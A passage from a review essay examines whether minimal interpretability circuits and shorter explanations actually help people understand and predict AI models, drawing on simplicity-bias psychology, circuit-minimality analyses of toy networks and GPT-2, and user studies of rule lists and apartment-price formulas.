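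This is good evidence that people neglect absences, but it doesn't rule out every other cause of the bias. Naming a mode for every machine also makes both explanations list three things, so neither is shorter or obviously easier to process. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo accept that ease of processing may also have contributed to the preference in their other puzzles.

Readers of circuit diagrams may make the same mistake, though this is the writer's inference and none of these studies tested it. A circuit diagram shows only the parts that the researchers kept, so readers have to remember the researchers' other claim, that the behaviour depends very little on everything else. In OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit, for example, the four main components have 32 connections that the circuit does not use. A reader who never thinks about those connections is unlikely to ask whether one of them matters for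 unusual strings.

Participants in the clock study could read which faults were absent but still gave them too little weight, so mentioning the excluded connections in a caption may not be enough. Drawing those connections as a labelled box might work better, as naming the low-power mode did. The comparison is imperfect because an excluded connection is still in the network and may be active, whereas an absent fault does nothing.

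### Ease, efficiency and accuracy

People who prefer simple explanations may not be responding to the number of causes at all. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* describes studies in which this preference disappeared when the researchers worded the complex explanation more accessibly, and also after people had seen several similar scenarios. Neither change altered the number of causes, so the researchers suggest that people prefer whatever is easier to process.

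Those newer studies also contradict Lombrozo's claim that the bias comes from people's priors, meaning how likely they think an explanation is before they consider the symptoms. The studies found that mathematical errors biased people's priors towards complex explanations. In "Inside Ockham's Razor", however, people's priors favoured simple explanations, though less strongly than their judgements did once they knew the effects. The direction of the bias in people's priors is therefore unsettled.

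Presentation also seems to have a large influence. *The Allure of Simplicity*, with 1,312 participants, reports that calling an explanation the "simplest" could lead people to choose it more often than the probabilities justified. Labels such as "most complex" or "most unifying" had less reliable effects. People resisted the "simplest" label better when the explanations were familiar and less mathematical, so they may find it harder to resist in technical explanations of AI.

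Small differences between scenarios may matter too. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) found that people thought simple explanations made the observed effects more likely. Johnson and colleagues had found the opposite in 2019 with very similar scenarios and questions. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo ran an extra study to check whether subtle differences in wording were responsible.

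Sehl, Denison and Friedman propose that people like simple explanations for the same reason they like efficient ways of getting things done. They tested this in seven experiments with 2,820 people, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*. Rost's *Brain Lessons* describes an example in which gozo flies turn purple if they eat both alion and balion, or if they eat a third mineral, calion. Some participants chose the most appealing explanation for why a fly was purple, and others chose the most appealing way to turn one purple. With no information about how reliable or common the causes were, people preferred the single mineral in both tasks.

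When Sehl and colleagues added that information, the preference often shrank or reversed. In another of Rost's examples, one molecule turns a rock both purple and rough 65 per cent of the time. Of two other molecules, one turns the rock purple and the other makes it rough, each 90 per cent of the time. If they work independently, they produce both changes 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Rost reports that people were more likely to choose the complex option, both as an explanation and as a method, when it had this kind of advantage. The University of Waterloo's press release, *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals*, omits these reversals and describes participants as consistently favouring the simpler options.

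The parallel between explaining and doing is informative, but it doesn't prove that efficiency explains both preferences. People might instead use the same rule of thumb about probability in each task.

*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies with 766 people, in which participants relied on simplicity more when their goal was to be accurate than when it was to be efficient. They usually combined simplicity with information about probability, and those who used simplicity made slower but more accurate judgements. These results seem to conflict with those of Sehl and colleagues, but both can be right because they concern different kinds of efficiency. Sehl and colleagues mean achieving a result with few causes, while the later studies are about judging explanations efficiently, so a person can think carefully and still prefer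 the explanation that needs fewer causes.

*How Occam's Razor Guides Human Inference* describes experiments in which people chose between statistical explanations of uncertain evidence. They favoured simpler explanations even in tasks where this could lower their overall performance. Artificial neural networks trained on comparable tasks showed a similar bias, but not in tasks where it was harmful. Simplicity in these experiments depended on mathematical properties of the explanations, such as their number of dimensions, so accessible wording seems unlikely to account for the whole effect.

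### When people prefer more causes

Most of the evidence that people prefer explanations with fewer causes comes from puzzles with invented facts, and the preference can reverse with more natural material. Zemla and colleagues found in 2017 that people judging everyday explanations preferred complex ones. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps* similarly contrasts laboratory studies with natural settings, and urges caution about experiments that use alien illnesses.

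One likely reason is that, outside such puzzles, extra causes can help explain an effect. In the clock puzzle, every fault always produces its effect, so once the spring-plugs explain both problems, another fault adds nothing. But smoking, poor diet and family history can each raise a person's risk of heart disease, so an explanation that includes all three makes the illness less surprising. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo think that many of the studies showing a preference for complexity had this structure. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, Liquin and Lombrozo likewise found that the preference for simplicity depends on how the causes are arranged and what people know about their probabilities.

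People may also want the causes in an explanation to be enough to produce the effect. According to *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, people preferred explanations that combined several relevant factors over those that named only the factor that differed between two cases. A combined explanation of a forest fire, for example, would include the dry wood as well as the match.

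In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (2020), Lim and Oppenheimer try to reconcile the two sets of findings. They propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. On this view, someone might accept a single cause for a broken window but expect several for the outbreak of a war. They also point out that the idea of simplicity usually combines the number of elements in an explanation with the consistency of the relationships among them.

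These results conflict with Lombrozo's less than they seem to. Lim and Oppenheimer, among others, relied on people's own ratings of how simple an explanation was. Those ratings may reflect the amount of detail and the number of mechanisms in an explanation, as well as the number of causes. A person could want a detailed account of how one root cause produced its effects, and so prefer an explanation with more detail but fewer causes.

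### Which simplicity people follow

Of the counts that researchers have compared directly, the number of unexplained causes best predicts which explanation people choose. The total number of causes fails to predict their choices in the diamond structure, where most people chose the explanation with more diseases. None of these experiments with invented causes measured description length in bits, so they don't directly support the idea that people prefer the shortest code.

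People probably prefer explanations that are easy to take in, and the number of unexplained causes is only a rough guide to that ease. Rewording a two-cause explanation removed the bias, which should not have happened if people cared about the number itself. The diamond result also fits this account, since a reader can take in "Hummel's disease caused the rest" as one story, even though the full explanation mentions three diseases.

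But ease of reading does not fully explain the preference for simpler explanations. Pacer and Lombrozo found that people preferred Hummel's disease more strongly as an explanation when it was more closely linked to the other two diseases, even though the competing explanations were the same. The closer link meant that people could predict more from knowing about Hummel's disease. The preference therefore seems to depend both on how easily people can take in an explanation and on how much they can infer from a few starting assumptions.

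People's preference for simpler explanations is only an indirect guide to which explanation is true. An explanation with fewer causes is often more probable when causes are rare and independent, and a single root cause can make a coincidence less puzzling. Outside those conditions, people can keep preferring the simpler explanation even when it is less probable, and they sometimes remember the evidence as favouring it more than it did. An engineer who finds the smaller of two circuits more convincing should therefore not count that feeling as evidence that the circuit is faithful.

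## Whether a minimal circuit is simple for a person

Automated circuit searches also favour small circuits, but only because researchers chose to score them by size. *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), favours methods that recover a model's causal pathways "precisely and concisely". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, cites seven papers for the convention that smaller circuits are easier to interpret. Its experiments compare circuits by size, running time and faithfulness, but don't test whether people find smaller ones easier to understand.

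A small circuit could still be hard to read, or it could be easy to read but give the reader false beliefs about the network. Researchers can check for false beliefs without recruiting participants, because whether those beliefs are true depends only on what the network does.

### Four grades of minimality

Researchers mean several things by "minimal", and Hadad and colleagues separate four of them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and six parts:

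| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | always 0 |

XOR, written ⊕, gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network XORs all six parts together. Since v₂ and v₃ always have the same value, they cancel out, and so do v₄ and v₅. Only v₁ is left, so the network outputs x₂.

To test a circuit, Hadad and colleagues keep its parts and drop the rest, which in this network is the same as setting them to 0. The circuit is faithful if it still outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs. They then define four grades, from weakest to strongest:

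| Grade | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks it | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | {v₁} |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is not subset-minimal, because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is enough. The pair {v₂, v₄} works because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither v₂ nor v₄ gives x₂ by itself.

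For the weakest grade, this report uses the full network as its example because removing v₆ doesn't change the output. Hadad and colleagues instead use {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} and write that it meets no stricter condition. But removing any one of those five parts changes the output, so it is locally minimal.

### What it costs to find a minimal circuit

Many search tools start with the whole network and try removing parts, testing each time whether the rest is still faithful. The tests take most of the time, so the number of tests is a good measure of cost. For a network with 1,000 parts, the procedures that Hadad and colleagues analyse need roughly this many:

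| Procedure | What it guarantees | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove parts in blocks, halving the range each time | a quasi-minimal circuit | 10 |
| Try removing each part once | it passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | 1,000 |
| Repeat until no single part can go | a locally minimal circuit | up to 500,500 |
| Test every possible circuit | a cardinally minimal circuit | about 10³⁰¹ |

The toy network shows how the procedures that need less computation can miss the smallest circuit. Removing one part at a time, in any order, eliminates only v₆, because no other part can be removed on its own. The search therefore returns five parts, although one would be enough. The result of the halving search depends on the order in which it removes parts. It returns the whole network if it starts from v₁ upwards, and {v₁, v₂, v₃} if it starts from v₆ downwards.

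Better software is unlikely to solve this in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of network that also forms part of most language models. They proved that finding a faithful circuit below a given size is NP-hard, even when the circuit has to match the network on only one input. This means no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. The problem remains NP-hard even for shallow networks. If NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, as most computer scientists assume, then no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Finding a small circuit that works on all inputs is even harder, but finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input is easy.

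These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They also point out that a well-known automated tool, which removes components one at a time if the effect is small, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. A diagram from such a tool may therefore contain many parts that make no difference, and a reader who assumes that every part matters will waste time on them.

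For small networks, Hadad and colleagues found a way to check how close a circuit is to the smallest possible. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose disturbance breaks any circuit that leaves out the whole group. A faithful circuit must contain at least one part from every blocking set, so it can't be smaller than the smallest collection of parts that does this. In a network of 31 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, some circuits from the ordinary one-pass search matched this limit, which proved that no smaller circuit would have been faithful.

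### Two faithful circuits that mislead their readers

The toy network has five subset-minimal circuits: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. These circuits can have no part in common, as with {v₁} and {v₂, v₄}. The calculations that follow extend Hadad and colleagues' example and are not in their paper.

Suppose that one engineer has read a diagram of {v₁} and another a diagram of {v₂, v₄}, and that each assumes the missing parts don't matter. The engineer who knows {v₁} predicts that setting v₂ to 0 in the full network will change nothing. The engineer who knows {v₂, v₄} predicts the same about v₁. Here is what happens:

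| x₁ | x₂ | Normal output | Output with v₂ set to 0 | Output with v₁ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |

Each engineer is wrong on half the inputs, but a quiz about outputs would not reveal this, because both can state the network's output correctly in every case.

Even if a circuit is only supposed to contain enough parts to produce the behaviour, the usual check for necessity wouldn't have warned the engineers against reading more into it. Setting v₁ to 0 breaks the full network, and so does setting v₂ and v₄ to 0 together. Both circuits therefore count as sufficient and necessary. People tend to give too little weight to what an explanation rules out, but remembering what each circuit rules out wouldn't help here, because the parts outside it do matter.

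In this network, the smaller circuits mislead their readers about more parts. The next table gives the number of parts, out of six, for which a reader would correctly predict the effect of setting that part alone to 0:

| Circuit | Highest grade it meets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} | locally minimal | 6 of 6 |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | locally minimal | 4 of 6 |
| {v₂, v₄} | subset-minimal | 3 of 6 |
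| {v₁} | cardinally minimal | 2 of 6 |

The one-at-a-time search got stuck on the five-part circuit, which is the most informative of the four. Hadad and colleagues built the network to separate the grades, so their example doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks.

The five-part circuit may not be the hardest to understand. A person could remember it as three chunks: v₁, which sets the output, and two pairs of parts that cancel out. Anyone who knows these chunks can work out the effect of removing any part. The circuit {v₂, v₄} has fewer parts, but a reader has to do some algebra to see why it outputs x₂. This is a guess about readers, but it shows why counting parts is a poor substitute for testing whether people understand a circuit.

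### Backup parts in GPT-2

A similar problem arose in one of the first detailed circuits from a real language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a drink to". The model nearly always favours "Mary" over "John". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour, called indirect object identification, to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

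The heads' method is easy to describe. They find the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the other. Some heads detect that "John" is a repeat. At the end of the sentence, others use this signal to turn attention away from "John". Three heads called name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

To check that they hadn't missed any copies, Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads started copying the name. Wang and colleagues added eight of these heads to the circuit and called them backup name movers. They suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't learn to depend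 on any one part.

Someone who had read a diagram that left out the backups would have expected the behaviour to stop. That would be a serious mistake for an engineer trying to remove a harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using this kind of research for safety.

Ordinary faithfulness tests did not show that the backups were needed. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler 13-head one, which left out the backups and two heads that push against the right answer. They scored each circuit by how strongly it favoured the right name over the wrong one. The full model scored 3.56. The 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of that, reaching 87 per cent of the model's score, and the 13-head circuit came closer, within 0.1.

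Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. For a circuit *C*, a model *M* and a set of disabled heads *K*, the score is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where *F* measures the preference for the right name. A complete circuit would score close to zero for every *K*. The 26-head circuit did well when they chose *K* at random or disabled one whole class of heads, and the 13-head circuit did much worse. But when they searched for the most damaging *K*, they found sets that gave the larger circuit a score of 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the full model's normal preference. The simpler circuit did about as badly. So even a circuit built to include the backups gave a poor account of what the model would do after some combinations of heads had been disabled.

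The two papers also use "minimal" in conflicting ways. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical chains of parts, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. By Hadad and colleagues' definitions, one chain alone can be minimal. The two chains together don't meet even the weakest of these definitions, because removing any single part leaves the other chain working. Wang and colleagues call the two chains together minimal, because they count a part as needed if it matters after some other parts have been disabled. A reader who sees only the word "minimal" can't tell whether the diagram includes backups.

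Wang and colleagues still learned something useful about the model from the circuit. Because the circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, they reasoned that repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence was about John. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

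### Several circuits and new inputs

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes non-unique circuits, which also occur outside toy networks, as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. Researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they carry out the analysis. For example, they have to decide in advance what counts as the smallest part. They also usually assume that each part performs one operation, so they may miss a part that performs two.

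An explanation can be useful without being unique. Someone who only wants to predict the toy network's normal output can use {v₁} or {v₂, v₄}, though {v₁} is the sensible choice. The choice matters more to someone who wants to edit the network or find which part causes an error. It also matters when a team presents a circuit as *the* mechanism, since a reader can't tell that another team might have found a different one.

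Two faithful descriptions can also predict different outputs once the inputs change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code. They kept some kinds of input out of training to test whether the models had learned a general rule. Then they simplified the models' internal representations, for example by keeping fewer dimensions or grouping similar states together, and compared the simplified versions with the originals.

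The simplified versions matched the original models more closely on familiar kinds of input than on new kinds. On the new kinds, a simplified version sometimes failed where the original succeeded, and sometimes did better than the original. The second kind of mismatch may be worse for oversight, because a person who studied the simplified version would expect the original to handle inputs that it actually gets wrong.

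Adolfi and colleagues offer a partial explanation for such failures. A search can efficiently find a circuit that matches the network on the inputs used in the search, but finding one that matches on every possible input is harder. A tool that finishes quickly on a large network has probably solved only the easier problem.

### Short descriptions of parameters

All the circuits so far are made of the network's built-in parts, such as heads and neurons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looks for better parts. It takes a small language model with 67 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that include its weights) and rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of much simpler matrices called subcomponents. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each input. Training keeps the number of important subcomponents low while preserving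 the model's output.

The method depends on a strict rule about the unimportant subcomponents. During training, each subcomponent runs at a strength of

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where *g* is its importance and *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. If a subcomponent is fully important (*g* = 1), its strength is always 1. If it is unimportant (*g* = 0), its strength can be anything from fully off to fully on. The model's output should stay about the same for every combination of values of *r*, and the training process searches for the combinations that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues call the method adversarial for this reason.

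Without such a rule, the shortest description could be worthless. Bushnaq and colleagues describe how someone could invent a separate subcomponent for every text in the training data, each built to give the right output for that text alone. Each text would then need only one subcomponent, so its description would be about as short as possible. But the result would be a lookup table that fails on new texts and reveals nothing about how the model works. The strict rule excludes it because switching on the subcomponents for other texts would disturb the output.

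The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second text, then the two sets together should work on both. The toy XOR network gives a rough picture of this. For each input, the rule makes every part with a value of 1 important, because removing any one of them would flip the output:

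| x₁ | x₂ | Important parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 1 | v₁, v₄, v₅ |
| 1 | 0 | v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| 1 | 1 | v₁, v₂, v₃ |

Each description covers one input and uses 2.5 parts on average. Together they give {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, the circuit that predicted every removal correctly.

Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the model's computation, meaning everything it does to turn an input into an output. Their method instead minimises the length of the description of the parameters involved, which they call "merely a proxy measure". A few simple subcomponents could still interact in complicated ways. Their early evidence suggests that the interactions are simpler than they might have been, but they consider it far from definitive. They also know of no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

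An arrow in their diagrams shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular input, but not what the second one did with the signal. So even a person who fully understood a diagram could not work out the model's output from it alone.

Their training also does not measure interpretation complexity, the term in Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion for how hard a description is for a particular reader to understand.

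Bushnaq and colleagues used their understanding of the model to edit one subcomponent by hand, which changed which emoticons the model predicted. They describe this as a proof of concept, and they had developed the method themselves. Still, it is better evidence of understanding than a small number of parts, because they changed the real model and got the result they expected.

### How far stricter tests help

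Defenders of minimal circuits can reply that most of these failures come from weak tests of faithfulness. If researchers tested circuits with more demanding interventions, the misleading ones would fail, and the smallest circuit that passed might be a good guide to the network.

The toy network supports this reply if the test is strict enough. One of Hadad and colleagues' tests replaces the parts outside a circuit with the values they would have on some other input, and requires the circuit to keep working whatever that input is. Both {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} pass, because values taken from a single input still cancel out. If the tester can take each part's value from a different input, both fail. The smallest circuit that passes is then {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, and it is the only one of that size. The stricter test removes the misleading circuits, but the smallest passing circuit grows from one part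 to five.

With an ordinary test, adding a part to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as happens when v₂ is added to v₁. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen with a test of this stricter kind, so a single pass through the parts is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit.

In trained networks, passing a stricter test did not require much larger circuits. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in four small image-processing networks. One version of the search tested each circuit on a few sample images. The other used a program called a verifier to prove that the circuit would match the network, within a set tolerance, on every image in a small region around the samples. They then used the verifier to check the circuits from the first version:

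| Task | Parts in the network | Average size with sample tests | Of these, matched throughout the region | Average size with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Recognising digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

The circuits with proofs were between 2 and 26 per cent larger, and all of them matched the network throughout the region. Most circuits from the ordinary search did not, even though the changes to the images were small. But the search with proofs took between 3 and 50 minutes, while the ordinary search took less than a second on average, and these networks have at most 72 parts. Verifiers can't yet handle the largest language models.

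Adversarial searches take less computation than proofs but give weaker guarantees. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents and measured how much it changed their model's predictions. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so a longer search could still change the output drastically.

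They don't think a stricter test is always better. Unused parts of a network can each add a little noise, and an adversary may be able to combine that noise to change the output. A test strict enough to rule this out could reject a short description that is right in nearly every case anyone cares about. They suggest choosing how strict to be based on the changes people will actually make to the model. This is sensible for an engineer with a planned edit, but an engineer looking for unknown faults can't list the relevant changes in advance.

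*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by requiring researchers to state which inputs and interventions a faithfulness score covers. Its method then gives a range for the true score that stays valid even if researchers decide when to stop by watching the results. Asiaee applied it to circuits for GPT-2's indirect-object task, confirming some claims of high faithfulness and finding no statistical support for some apparent differences between methods.

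The choice of interventions can greatly change how well a circuit matches the network. If a tester always removes everything outside {v₁} from the toy network, the circuit matches the network 100 per cent of the time. If the tester instead tosses a coin to decide whether to remove each outside part, the match falls to 62.5 per cent, because the circuit always matches when both inputs are 0 but matches only half the time on the other three input pairs.

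Some defenders also think critics have been too quick to find illusions. Researchers can swap part of a network's internal activity between two inputs to find out what information that part carries. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that a swap can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) answered that the critics' definition of an illusion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributed the illusions found in practice to how the critics had trained and evaluated the method.

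A circuit can pass even the strictest of these tests and still mislead a reader about backups. Suppose three parts always compute the same value and the network outputs the majority. Any two of them form a circuit that stays correct whatever happens to the third. One part alone cannot guarantee the output, so no faithful circuit is smaller than a pair. Someone who reads about one pair may conclude that the network needs both parts, but disabling either one does not change the output, because the other two of the three still agree.

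A reader who needs to know about backups therefore has to ask about them directly. Adolfi and colleagues show that this is feasible for a small group of parts, even in a network where finding the smallest circuit is infeasible. For ten suspected parts and a given input, a researcher can run 1,023 tests, each disabling a different combination, and see which combinations change the output.

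## Whether shorter explanations help people predict a model

Up to 2024, researchers who tested how well people could use explanations of different lengths mostly worked with systems far simpler than a language model, such as lists of rules and formulas for apartment prices. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed the field as of May 2022 and found that most user studies relied on simple models and few tested complex ones with non-experts.

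### Longer rules and new concepts

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) told participants that a machine-learning system had learned what various aliens liked to eat. Participants saw observations about an alien, a recommended meal and a list of rules, such as that a calm alien wants dairy or vegetables. They had to decide whether the meal fitted the rules. As in Lombrozo's experiments, the aliens kept people from relying on what they already knew. A medical version used the same logic, with symptoms and drugs instead of moods and meals.

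The researchers wrote the rules themselves and made them more complicated in three ways. They added lines (2, 6 or 10 in total) or put more items in each line. They introduced up to five new concepts, such as "windy" for an alien that is coughing or checking the news. They repeated conditions in more of the rules. Of the 600 people recruited, 452 did well enough on practice questions to stay in the analysis.

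Each extra line added three to four seconds to people's response time, so a ten-line list took nearly half a minute longer than a two-line list. Ratings fell by about 1.4 points out of 10 over the same range. Narayanan and colleagues report much less effect on accuracy. In the medical version, however, accuracy fell reliably as the lists got longer and rose reliably with the number of new concepts. The researchers suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people slow down and think more carefully.

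Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, extended the experiment to two more tasks. Besides checking a recommendation, people had to make one themselves, or say whether changing one observation would change the alien's satisfaction with it. These are the estimated effects across the two versions:

| Change to the explanation | Extra time per question | Extra difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Effect on accuracy |
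|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 lines to 10 | 8 to 9 seconds | 0.4 | none detected |
| From 1 new concept to 5 | about 24 seconds | 0.7 to 1.0 | none detected |
| Naming each concept instead of writing it out | 8 to 13 seconds | 0.1 to 0.2 | none detected |

Lage and colleagues round the first two effects on time to 10 and 20 seconds, which are the totals for eight extra lines and four extra concepts. Each extra line added about one second and each new concept about six, so a designer who wants people to answer quickly should worry more about new concepts than about lines.

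The type of question affected accuracy more than the explanation did. In the experiment on length, people's odds of answering correctly were less than a quarter as high when the question was about a changed observation as when they made their own recommendation. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which accepted any combination of correct foods or drugs as a recommendation.

Length may still affect understanding. The instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, so people could make up for a harder explanation by taking longer. The researchers also dropped everyone who failed the practice questions, which left only 367 of the 900 people they recruited. The rules stayed on the screen, so participants could look up each answer. The experiments measured how long people took to use an explanation rather than what they learned from it. As in Feldman's amoeba experiments, the longer rules also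 described a more complicated system.

Comparing explanations that name a concept with ones that write it out avoids this last problem, because both versions have the same logic. Naming a concept is also close to compression, which defines a recurring pattern once and then refers to it by name. Narayanan and colleagues liken it to naming the nodes of a neural network. People were 12 to 15 seconds slower with names in their study, although they had expected names to save time. Lage and colleagues also found a delay.

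However, the names may not have shortened anything. If a concept combines two conditions and the rules use it twice, as they did in the later study, writing it out takes four terms and naming it takes five (three for the definition and one for each use). With five uses, writing it out would take ten terms and naming it would take eight. People had also only just met the new concepts, so these were not yet chunks in the way that a castled king is for a chess master, although Lage and colleagues call them "cognitive chunks". A fairer test of compression would give people names that they could use many times and learn well.

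### Predicting a price and missing a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came closer to shortening an explanation without changing the system's behaviour. In its four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

In the first experiment, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some people learned that the model used only two of them, floor area and number of bathrooms, while others learned that it used all eight. Within each group, some saw the formula and others saw only the prices it produced. The two-fact formula added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both formulas gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in people's behavior came from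 how the model was presented.

After practising on ten apartments, people guessed what the model would predict for a new one, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers invented the last apartment to test whether people would notice a mistake by the model. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model overpriced it by counting every bathroom at full value. The apartment had no true price, but people who worked without a model gave lower estimates than those who had one. An estimate well below the model's price was therefore a sign that someone had noticed the problem.

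The averages come from the version of the paper published in 2021:

| What people saw | Error in predicting the model | Own estimate for the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts, formula visible | $132,000 | $1.48 million |
| Two facts, formula hidden | $206,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight facts, formula visible | $261,000 | $1.38 million |
| Eight facts, formula hidden | $239,000 | $1.25 million |

People who saw the short formula were clearly the best at predicting the model, with about half the error of people who saw the long one. People who saw the long formula did worse than people who saw only examples of the model's prices, even though the formula showed exactly how the model worked. These results are probably the best evidence in the literature that a shorter explanation can help people predict a model.

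The same formula made people worse at noticing the mistake. People who could see a formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who could not, and people with the short visible formula gave the highest estimates. The reliable difference was between visible and hidden formulas, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not think the number of facts strongly affected error detection. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices ten times lower, produced almost the same pattern.

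The divergence may be due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People gave their own estimate while their guess about the model was still on the screen. Those who understood the formula had correctly guessed that the model would give a very high price, which may have raised their own estimate. People who couldn't see the formula often wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and their low guess may have pulled their own estimate in the right direction.

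The other possible reason is that people studying a formula may not look closely at the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the visible formula disappeared. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-fact model without first predicting its estimates, so they had no guess of their own to anchor on, but the disadvantage came back. It largely disappeared again for people who saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

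The fourth experiment suggests that anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers favour "information overload", but a formula with two facts in it seems too short to overload people. Perhaps the formula distracted them from the bathrooms. If so, shortening an explanation further would not solve the problem, but a warning about unusual cases might.

A short formula can still help someone who is looking for mistakes. The researchers designed the trap by reading their own formula and noticing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this weakness would have been harder to find in a hidden model. Participants had the same formula, but their task was to price one apartment after another.

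These results concern one kind of model and people with no special training. The experiments also tested whether people follow a model's good advice. For ordinary apartments, the short visible formula made no significant difference to whether they did.

### Whether any explanation helps prediction

The price formulas were complete descriptions of very simple models. For more complicated models, people usually get partial explanations of individual predictions, and it is less clear that these help at all.

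Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new ones, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then repeated their predictions. In the other, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do after a change to the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so students could not do well by just giving the true answer.

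They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the few words or facts that influenced a prediction most. Anchor gives a short rule under which the prediction would very probably stay the same. A third method shows a similar known case, called a prototype, and a fourth shows a series of edits that would reverse the prediction. The fifth combines the other four.

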